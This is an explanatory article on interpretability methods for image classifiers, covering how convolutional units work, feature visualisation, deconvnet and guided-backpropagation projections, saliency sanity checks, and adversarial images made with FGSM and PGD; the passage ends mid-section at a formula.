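# Visualising the Patterns That Network Units Respond To, and Comparing Them with Clean and Adversarial Images

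## Units, their preferred patterns and adversarial images

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". Through most of the 2010s the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through a stack of layers, each containing many small pattern detectors. The detectors form during training, which adjusts millions of numbers until the labels come out right, so the network's designers do not know beforehand what any one detector responds to. Feature visualisation produces a synthetic picture of the pattern that makes one detector respond most strongly. Researchers can then compare that picture with a real photograph to check whether the photograph contains the pattern.

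The method has a forerunner in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys methods for doing this kind of experiment on artificial networks. Artificial networks are much easier to study, because a researcher can read every weight and calculate how changing any pixel would change any response. But an attacker can use the same calculation to alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, yet the network labels it differently. These adversarial images are a hard test for any explanation based on preferred patterns.

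### How pixels become a decision

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, say three pixels by three. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, usually together with a constant. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position. The layer repeats this calculation across the image, and the resulting grid of activations is the filter's activation map.

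For a black-and-white image, a filter that detects vertical edges could have these nine weights:

```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

The filter subtracts the left column of a patch from the right column. Suppose an image is six pixels wide, black (0) in its left half and white (1) in its right half, so that every row reads 0 0 0 1 1 1. As the filter slides from left to right, it gives 0, 3, 3, 0, responding only where the image changes from black to white.

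A layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and each produces an activation map, or channel. A unit is one channel treated as a single detector. In layers near the output, which have no sliding filters, a unit is a single neuron. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* uses the word more broadly, for anything from one neuron at one position up to a whole layer.

Each later layer does the same arithmetic on the activation maps of the layer below. An activation's receptive field is the part of the original image that can affect it. With three-by-three filters that move one pixel at a time, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. Most networks also shrink the maps between layers, which makes the receptive field grow much faster. Deeper units can therefore respond to larger and more complicated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata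 and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a 2014 Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and its later layers for wheels and floppy ears. One unit responds to cars by combining wheel detectors at the bottom of its filter with window detectors at the top. The last layer turns the activations below it into one score per class, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities.

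A screen can show a first-layer filter as a tiny colour picture, because the filter's weights apply to red, green and blue. The edge filter above would appear as a dark stripe beside a light one. Deeper filters cannot be displayed this way. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that such a filter has as many weights at each position as the previous layer has channels, often hundreds, while a screen has only three colours. The larger problem is that each weight now applies to another unit's activation, so a large weight on channel 212 means little unless one knows what channel 212 responds to. Voss and colleagues can compress the channels to three to show the weights' spatial structure, but to interpret that structure they label each channel with its feature visualisation. They compare this labelling to naming variables while reverse-engineering a program.

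### Three ways to study a unit

The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These are called the unit's dataset examples. The images are real, and a researcher can also look at images that activate the unit moderately or weakly to see where its response fades out. But Nguyen and colleagues list several drawbacks. The collection may lack the most informative images, and the top nine may all show one kind of pattern when the unit responds to several. It is also often unclear which part of a photograph matters. In Molnar's example, the top images for a unit all show a dog with a tennis ball, so the unit could be responding to the dog, the ball or both.

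Attribution deals with that last problem for one image at a time. It maps the parts of an image that contributed to a response or a decision, so in the dog photograph it might highlight the ball. The map does not show whether the unit responds to the ball's colour, roundness or fuzz, or what other objects would activate it, so it is not a general description of the unit.

Feature visualisation searches the input space of all possible images, not just the collection, for one that makes a(x) large. The usual method is activation maximisation, which changes an image step by step to increase the unit's response. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that this separates what causes a response from what tends to accompany the cause. For example, if a tennis ball had no effect on the unit, the search would not favour images containing one. However, the search generally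 yields one extreme example, which may look unlike anything the network meets in use.

The methods work better together. For InceptionV1's curve detectors, Olah and colleagues found curves in both the visualisations and the dataset examples, then tested the units on artificial curves. The units fired only when a curve was near the expected orientation, and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Many units are harder to interpret.

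Unit 55 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no evident feature in common. A unit that responds to several unrelated patterns is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues attribute such units to superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has units by spreading a feature over several units that mainly detect other things. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a dedicated car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature across units that mostly detect dogs.

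In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether single units are the right thing to study. They summed the activations of a layer's units with random weights and found that the photographs scoring highest on this sum resembled one another about as much as the top photographs for a single unit did. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert later found that random combinations of units often seem interpretable, but less often than single units, so single units remain a reasonable place to start.

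### Adversarial images and projected gradient descent

The same 2013 paper introduced the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy and colleagues took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled every altered version "ostrich", though the alterations were hard to see.

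The effect of a change to an image depends on its direction in input space, not just its size. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51% of them right.

The gradient gives that direction. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss J, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. A single step with ε = 0.007, about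 the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, changed InceptionV1's label for a photograph.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used attack of those that rely on gradients alone, and gives the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{t}} J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

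Here x is the original image, xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, θ is the network's weights and y is the true label. ∇ is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether it is positive or negative at each pixel. The step size α sets how far each pixel moves in one step, and ε limits how far it may move in total. B is the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside this limit back to the nearest allowed value. Attackers often run the procedure several times from random starting points within the limit and keep the best result.

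Despite its name, the rule as written performs gradient ascent, since it increases the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can increase that label's score instead, and one who wants a certain unit to fire can replace J with that unit's activation.

### The edge filter, worked by hand

The nine weights of the edge filter form a list w, and the nine pixels of a patch form a list x. Leaving out the constant and the replacement of negative sums, the filter's response is the dot product w·x, the sum of each weight times its pixel.

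The preferred pattern can be found only if the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is fixed. Otherwise doubling the contrast would double the response, and there would be no maximum. Among inputs of length 1, the dot product is largest for the one that points in the same direction as w. Six of the weights have size 1, so w has length √6 and the best input is w/√6. The feature visualisation for this unit is therefore a picture of the filter. Each of its rows is −0.41, 0, 0.41, where negative values are darker than mid-grey. The response is 6/√6 = √6, or about 2.45.

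On a plain grey patch, where every pixel is 0.5, the filter's response is 0. An attacker can shift each pixel by at most 0.1 and does so in the direction of its weight's sign. The left column falls to 0.4, the right column rises to 0.6, and the middle column, whose weights are zero, can stay at 0.5. The response becomes 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. Because the filter only multiplies and adds, the same shift raises the response by 0.6 on any other patch. PGD with a step size of 0.03 reaches this response in four steps. The first three raise it to 0.18, 0.36 and 0.54. The fourth would bring the shift to 0.12, so the projection limits the shift to 0.1 and the response to 0.6.

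A rise of 0.6 is small compared with the 3 that a full black-to-white edge produces, but the rise is larger for larger inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues show that for n weights of average size m, the response grows by εmn, which here is 0.1 × 2/3 × 9 = 0.6. The growth is proportional to the number of weights, even though no pixel moves further. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. If all weights have the same size, the aligned shift therefore has √n times the effect of a typical random one. That is about 12 times for a colour filter of 7 by 7 pixels, and about 388 times for weights that cover a whole colour image of 224 by 224.

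Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a model with no hidden layers, which classified handwritten 3s and 7s using one weighted sum of the pixels. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images, but shifting each pixel by 0.25, in a direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the rate to 99%. They note that, to a person, the pattern of the shift does not look related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

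It is less certain how far the arithmetic applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they behave almost linearly, like the filter. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing how a network's output changes along the line from a clean image to its adversarial version. The slope of the output changed more often in that direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption that the slope is constant. The gradient still gives a useful direction at each point, but it changes along the way, so an attack that recalculates it at every step has an advantage over one that does not.

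### One gradient, two uses

The gradient of the edge filter's response is w for any starting image, and both feature visualisation and the attack follow it. Visualisation starts from noise or plain grey and raises the chosen unit's activation, while limiting some property of the whole picture, such as its total contrast. An attack starts from a photograph and changes it, usually to produce a wrong label, while limiting the change to each pixel.

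A unit's preferred pattern can be hard to distinguish from an adversarial image. Nguyen and colleagues show that activation maximisation from random noise, with no constraint to keep the image natural, can produce a pattern that looks like static but that a network classifies as "bell pepper". A similar search starting from a photograph of a school bus can produce an image that still looks like a school bus but that a network labels "ostrich". Researchers who want a readable visualisation therefore have to add constraints, so the resulting picture depends on both the constraints and the unit.

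So a strong activation does not by itself establish that an image contains the pattern shown in the unit's visualisation. In the attacked grey patch, the preferred pattern is barely visible. The patch runs from slightly dark on the left to slightly light on the right, which is the filter's own pattern at low contrast. The case is less clear for a wheel detector deep inside a network. If it fires on an altered photograph of a panda, the attack may have drawn a faint wheel or strengthened a round shape that was already there. It may also have produced the response through many small changes in which nobody could find a wheel, and then the picture of a wheel does not explain why the unit fired.

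## Projecting a unit's response back to pixels in AlexNet

A unit's activation map shows where in a photograph the unit responded, but not which shapes or colours caused the response. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) recovered these by running the network backwards from a single activation to produce an image. They trained an eight-layer network, closely related to AlexNet, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

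### Running the layers backwards

After applying their filters and setting negative sums to zero (ReLU), many layers shrink their activation maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, works through these operations in reverse order. Zeiler and Fergus pass a photograph through the original network, choose one activation, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and send the result back through the deconvnet.

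Max-pooling discards positions, so the forward pass records them. If a region holds 1, 7, 3 and 2, pooling keeps the 7, and a "switch" stores its position. On the way back to pixels, the deconvnet puts the incoming value in that position and zeros in the other three. It then rectifies the signal, setting negative values to zero, because the activations it reconstructs are never negative. Finally, it applies the layer's filters in transposed form. Each value adds a copy of the filter's weights, multiplied by that value, to the layer below, and overlapping copies are summed. With the edge filter, whose rows are −1, 0, 1, a value of 2 would add a patch whose rows are −2, 0, 2.

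These steps repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. Because the switches come from one photograph, the projection looks like a small piece of that photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out, so it does not show in general what activates the unit. To see how much the pattern could vary, Zeiler and Fergus separately projected each channel's nine strongest activations on ImageNet's validation photographs.

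### What the projections showed

Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had units that responded to text and to textures such as mesh. The patterns in layer 4 were closer to particular classes, such as dog faces and birds' legs. Those in layer 5, the last convolutional layer, were whole objects in varying poses, including keyboards and dogs. The nine photographs that most strongly activated one layer-5 unit had little in common, but the projections picked out the grass in the background, which would have been hard to guess from the photographs alone.

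The pictures also exposed faults in AlexNet's design. Its first layer moved filters of 11 by 11 pixels across the image four pixels at a time. The filters themselves, viewed without the deconvnet, detected very fine or very coarse detail and little in between. Projections from the second layer contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a layer samples an image too sparsely, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the four-pixel steps. They cut the filters to 7 by 7 and the steps to two pixels. The new network left the true label out of its top five predictions for 16.5% of validation images, against 18.1% for their own copy of AlexNet. Six networks together reached 14.8% on the test set, against 16.4% for AlexNet's five-network version. Because Zeiler and Fergus changed the filter size and the step size at once, these figures do not separate the effects of the two changes.

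They checked the projections by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the activity of the strongest layer-5 channel and the probability of the correct class at each position. The channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that structure was the dog's face, and hiding it also made "Pomeranian" much less probable. When the face was hidden and the ball was visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

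In one of the other two examples, the strongest channel responded to the text on a car, but the correct label depended most on the wheel. In the other, a scene with several objects, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the label depended on a dog. A projection can therefore accurately show what a unit responds to but still explain the label poorly.

### Three rules for passing back through a ReLU

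Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) showed in *Striving for Simplicity* that a good classifier does not need max-pooling. Their network had none, so there were no switches to record. The deconvnet still gave clear patterns for the first three layers without a photograph, but it produced no recognisable structure for higher layers. They attributed this to higher units responding to many different patterns, so that a backward pass needs a photograph to select one of them.

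Plain backpropagation, the ordinary way of calculating a gradient, does use the photograph. It differs from the deconvnet mainly at the ReLU. Suppose three activations enter a ReLU as (2, −1, 3) on the way up, and the signal arriving from above on the way down is (−4, 5, 6). In plain backpropagation, the −4 means that raising the first activation would lower the response of the chosen unit. Springenberg and colleagues combined the two existing rules into a third, guided backpropagation:

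| Rule | A value passes if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain backpropagation | the forward input is positive | (−4, 0, 6) |
| Deconvnet | the backward signal is positive | (0, 5, 6) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0, 6) |

Only the first rule gives a true gradient. The second position was switched off in the forward pass, so a small change there would have no effect, but the deconvnet still passes the 5 back. Guided backpropagation blocks the 5, but it also drops the −4, which marks a position where activity lowers the unit's response. It keeps only the structure that was present and raised the response.

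Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures with or without switches. To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their trained network and also tried a network that had used pooling from the start. In both networks, guided backpropagation produced cleaner-looking pictures than the deconvnet. But they judged this by eye, and a picture could look clean simply because the original photograph was clean.

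### The image-recovery objection

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that an untrained network can produce such pictures. They proved that in a network with one convolutional layer and random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, guided backpropagation from any class score returns approximately the input image if there are enough filters.

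To see why, consider a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), and four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two have a positive dot product with the patch, so only those two fire. Their sum is (2, 0), which points in the same direction as the patch. The information about the patch comes from which filters fired, not from the filters themselves.

Guided backpropagation computes nearly the same sum. It adds up the filters that fired, each multiplied by a weight from the layer above, but leaves out those with negative weights. With many random filters, the remaining ones still average out to the patch. Plain backpropagation keeps the negative weights, so about half the filters are subtracted and the result is noise. The deconvnet without pooling also gives noise, because it includes filters that did not fire. With max-pooling, the switches mostly mark places where a filter fired,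 so the deconvnet recovers the image too. This fits the trouble Springenberg and colleagues had with the deconvnet in a network without pooling.

Small filters make the recovery easy because a colour patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains only 27 numbers. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to recover it closely. In a network without sliding filters, where every neuron takes the whole image as input, 70,000 neurons gave a worse picture than 64 small filters.

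After training, the projection recovers only part of the image. In a trained VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier from 2014, many background patches activate nothing in the higher layers, so they disappear from the picture. This filtering hardly depends on which class score is projected back. Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet images, projected back from two randomly chosen class scores for each, and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for plain backpropagation than for the other two rules. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the layers above, which turn features into class scores, the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

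They also made an adversarial image by using the fast gradient sign method to alter a photograph of a panda until VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided and deconvnet maps barely changed. The guided maps both look like a panda, with no trace of the hat. This comparison was made by eye on one photograph. The plain map also explains little, because it is noisy and a change in it does not identify what the network took for a busby.

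### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this suspicion into a general test. If a map explains what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the map. They did this to Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, in 17 stages, starting from the output and working down. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, and used several statistics to measure how similar the maps were before and after randomisation.

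Randomising parts of the network changed the plain gradients and the maps from GradCAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's activation maps by their effect on the class score. The maps from guided backpropagation did not change, however much of the network was randomised. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided maps from the trained network and the completely randomised one were virtually indistinguishable.

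Another test shuffled the training labels instead of altering the trained weights. Networks trained on the shuffled labels memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. The guided map of a handwritten zero changed somewhat, but it still marked most of the digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a classical program that outlines objects without any training. Its outlines can match what a viewer expects the network to use, and the viewer then takes them as an explanation of the network's decision.

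*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* repeated the randomisation in 2021 and again found that methods which do not modify the gradient are sensitive to the weights.

### Replies to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained and a random network could both highlight it, and the match would reveal little about the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided maps of a network trained on this task highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network covered both halves.

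That is good evidence that guided maps can depend on the weights. It does not answer the complaint about classes, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks rather than different class scores in one network. The result also fits the image-recovery account if training taught the convolutional layers to filter out baboons.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise how these checks are scored. A method that produced new random noise every time would score very well, because two samples of noise are uncorrelated, and noisy gradient maps have some of the same advantage. They also argue that when randomisation starts from the top, strong activations in the intact lower layers tend to dominate the random layers above. If two groups of activations are equally large but one is at least ten times as strong, their formula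 gives a chance of about 3% at most that both raise a randomly weighted neuron's input and the weaker group raises it more. An accurate map should therefore keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised.

Binder and colleagues also ran a test without randomising the network. They blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. It fell further with guided backpropagation than with plain gradients, even though guided backpropagation does worse in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues still accept that changing the weights should change an explanation, and object only to using the similarity score to rank methods. Their point about intact layers cannot explain the X-ray result, because no trained layer was left in that case.

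In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) extended the image-recovery proof to a wider range of random weights and to several related methods. They doubt that strong activations explain how the maps look, because projecting back only the weakest tenth of the non-zero activations in a higher layer gave nearly the same maps as projecting back the strongest tenth. Setting most of the weights to zero did destroy the maps. They conclude that such a map shows which information from the image reaches the decision, and should not be read as a score of how much each pixel mattered.

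Guided backpropagation still has a poor reputation despite the dispute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, uses it as an example of a method that fails sanity checks because of its modified backward rule.

### What a projection can still show

Most of these tests start from a class score, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from single units in convolutional layers. Although two class scores can give the same map, a grass unit and a dog-face unit might not. However, Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work by Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi in which some backward methods failed to distinguish between neurons, so whether a map is specific to its unit needs checking in each case.

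A projection is most useful for narrowing down which part of a dataset example a unit responded to. It can suggest, for instance, that the unit responded to the grass rather than the animal standing on it, which a researcher can test by covering the grass. It can also show what the trained layers have filtered out, if the researcher makes the same map with random weights and disregards whatever appears in both. Zheng and colleagues used projections from successive layers in this way on a photograph of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, that VGG-16 labelled "tub". Colour and background faded from layer to layer, while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. This plausibly explains the mistake, but they did not report removing the drain to see whether the label changed.

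The projection takes its detail from the photograph, so it cannot show what else would activate the unit. Optimising an image from noise avoids this problem, but the result may activate the network along a different path than a photograph does, a possibility that later studies tested by comparing the two paths. The projection's reliance on the photograph is a serious problem when an adversarial panda image activates a wheel detector, because the projection would probably show a piece of panda whether or not the attack had added a faint wheel there. Covering that piece would at least establish whether the detector was responding to it.

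## Optimising an image for one unit of InceptionV1

Activation maximisation does not need a photograph. In principle, everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the unit's response, but the constraints that make the image readable also affect what appears in it.

### The search from noise

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method on small networks with three hidden layers. They trained some of these on handwritten digits and others on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. For each unit, they looked for

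$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x:\ \lVert x\rVert=\rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where hᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i in layer j and θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed. As with the edge filter, the image must have a fixed length, here ‖x‖ = ρ.

The search begins with every pixel at a random value between 0 and 1. Erhan and colleagues calculated the gradient of the unit's activation, moved the image a small step along it, and rescaled the result to the average length of the images in the dataset. They repeated this until the activation had almost stopped rising. With step size η, one round is

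$$x \leftarrow \rho\,\frac{x+\eta\,\nabla_x h_{ij}}{\lVert x+\eta\,\nabla_x h_{ij}\rVert}$$

For the edge filter, whose gradient is the same for every image, suppose ρ is 1 and the starting noise gives a response of 0. With η = 0.5, the first three rounds raise the response to 1.90, 2.34 and 2.43, close to the maximum of 2.45. Each round adds the edge pattern, and the rescaling shrinks what remains of the noise.

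The gradient of a deeper unit changes as the image changes, so different starting images could lead to different patterns. Erhan and colleagues tried nine starting images per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also tested each unit's pattern on other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. But on patches 20 pixels wide, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. They suspected that larger images were too varied for one simple picture to represent a higher unit, and InceptionV1's inputs are much larger, at 224 pixels wide.

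The method works for any quantity that has a gradient. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, compares five targets:

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activations at all positions together |
| Layer | The squares of all activations in the layer |
| Class score | The score for one class before softmax |
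| Class probability | The same class's probability after softmax |

Most of their pictures use the channel target, which rewards the pattern at every position, so the pattern tends to repeat across the picture. Google's DeepDream images used the layer target, which exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

The choice between score and probability matters for output units. If aᵢ is the score of class i and pᵢ its probability, the gradient of the probability is

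$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = p_i\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

Because of the sum in the brackets, the search can raise pᵢ by lowering the scores of other classes, without adding anything to the image that belongs to class i. The factor pᵢ in front also makes the first steps tiny, since it is only 0.001 if the network gives 1,000 classes equal probability for a noise image. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor but keeps the sum.

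Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images by maximising the score before softmax than by maximising the probability after it. Reformulating the probability to make it easier to optimise did not help. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues prefer the logarithm of the probability. They point out that an image made to raise the score for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the score for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, so it may not show what distinguishes the hartebeest unit. The two groups may disagree because they constrained their images differently. Nguyen and colleagues used a learned image generator, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say makes probability a workable target.

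### Why the bare search produces noise

On InceptionV1, the search alone fills the image with high-frequency patterns, in which light and dark alternate every pixel or two. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not remove these patterns by tuning the step size. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit normally detects also appears, but the high-frequency patterns still dominate.

Layers that skip positions are part of the cause. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row of seven covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice and the others once. If every weight is 1 and the three outputs matter equally, the gradient along the row is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. Each step therefore brightens pixels 3 and 5 twice as much as their neighbours, although the unit's pattern doesn't require it. In two dimensions, the same effect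 produces a checkerboard. Max-pooling makes the gradient even more uneven, since it passes the gradient only to the position that held the largest activation in each region. With two-by-two regions, three positions in four receive no gradient.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues proposed another cause in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). In networks like AlexNet, some first-layer filters detect broad edges and others detect fine stripes. Natural images contain much more broad than fine structure. On ImageNet photographs, the five broadest edge filters had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds may need much larger weights on the fine filters to compensate. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would favour fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues call this hypothesis tentative,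 and it is compatible with the checkerboard explanation.

These patterns raise the response in the same way as adversarial changes. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) argue for excluding them because a network is trained only on natural images, so its behaviour on anything else is essentially unspecified and of little interest. This is reasonable for studying how a unit responds to photographs, but it is a limitation for studying attacks, because the constraints exclude the sort of pattern that an attacker adds.

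### Smoothing

One way to constrain the search is to subtract a penalty R(x) from the activation, so that the search maximises a(x) − R(x). Another is to alter the image slightly after each step, which Yosinski and colleagues write as

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

where r is an operation such as a blur.

Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Leaving out a scaling factor, Mahendran and Vedaldi define it as

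$$R(x)=\sum_{u,v,k}\Big(\big(x_{v,u+1,k}-x_{v,u,k}\big)^2+\big(x_{v+1,u,k}-x_{v,u,k}\big)^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

where u and v give a pixel's position and k its colour channel. In a single row of pixels, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 costs 4, while one jump from 0 to 1 costs 1. The exponent β decides how the penalty treats that jump. With β = 1, a gradual rise in four steps of 0.25 also costs 1. With β = 2 it costs only 0.25, so the search prefers a soft edge to a sharp one. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in their images, and that β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the picture.

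Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. Both methods suppress real edges along with the noise, so a unit that responds to fine mesh or fur may appear to respond to something smoother. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but not across strong edges, reduces the problem a little.

Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other operations. One shrinks every pixel value slightly at each step, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. Another sets the faintest pixels to zero, and the third does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation. They estimated a pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient and summing over the three colours. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable pictures. One combination tended to give broad shapes, another fine detail, and another a few separate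 regions on an empty background. They recommend looking at all four together. The target unit was the same each time, so the differences in style came from the settings, and the empty background does not mean that the unit ignores backgrounds.

### Moving the image between steps

Transformation robustness requires the picture to keep working when it moves a little. For random shifts, or jitter, the search maximises the average activation over all shifts τ up to some limit:

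$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\mathrm{shift}(x,\tau))\big]$$

Each step uses a new random shift, so there is no need to calculate this average. A checkerboard of single pixels turns into its negative when it moves by one pixel, so the next step is likely to undo what the last one added, whereas a wheel barely changes when it moves that far. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that jitter compensates for the positions that early layers skip, because over many steps each pixel takes each place in the grid. For AlexNet's "tree frog" unit, jitter gave larger and crisper shapes.

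Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels. This assumes that a unit's pattern survives such changes. A unit that depended on exact position or angle would look more tolerant of them than it is. If it responded most strongly to a fragile pixel pattern, the picture would not show that pattern.

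### Learned image generators

A stronger constraint limits the search to images that a second network can generate. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The codes are the 4,096 activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The generator was trained to rebuild a photograph from its code, to match the photograph's activations in CaffeNet, and to produce images that another network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, would classify as real.

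Nguyen and colleagues then kept all weights fixed and searched for the best code y:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_y\big(\Phi_h(G(y))-\lambda\lVert y\rVert\big)$$

G(y) is the generated image, Φₕ is the activation of the chosen unit, and λ, set to 0.005, keeps the code small. Each number in the code is also limited to a range typical of real photographs. The gradient passes from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code, so one step can change a whole object instead of separate pixels.

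For CaffeNet's own classes, the pictures look almost like photographs. The "lawn mower" picture contains grass, and Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the unit has learned to respond to grass as well. But the generator was also trained on ImageNet, where mowers and grass often appear together, so the grass could have come from the generator instead.

In a relevant test described in the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues trained a CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels and used the usual generator to make pictures for its units. The pictures had the swapped colours, so the generator had not forced natural colours on them. This test does not settle the question about the grass, and the survey acknowledges that a powerful generator may make a visualisation more misleading.

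In another case, the researchers searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network still reported a bird. The edited photograph is much better evidence than the generated images, though the researchers got the idea for the experiment from them.

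The generator's pictures were less clear for InceptionV1 than for CaffeNet, and worse again for a 50-layer ResNet, a later and deeper design. Faces came out badly even on CaffeNet. The 2016 paper also reports no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognisable it was. Since Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings by picture quality, the clearest picture may not be the one that activates the unit most strongly. Later methods, such as MACO, VITAL and sampling from diffusion models, also try to make natural-looking pictures and extend the work to newer networks.

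### Searching in waves instead of pixels

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert changed the coordinates in which the search takes its steps. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine stripes. In natural images the broad waves are much stronger. The search can work on numbers z that describe the waves, with a scale factor s for each frequency that makes up for this imbalance:

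$$x = C\,F^{-1}(s\odot z)$$

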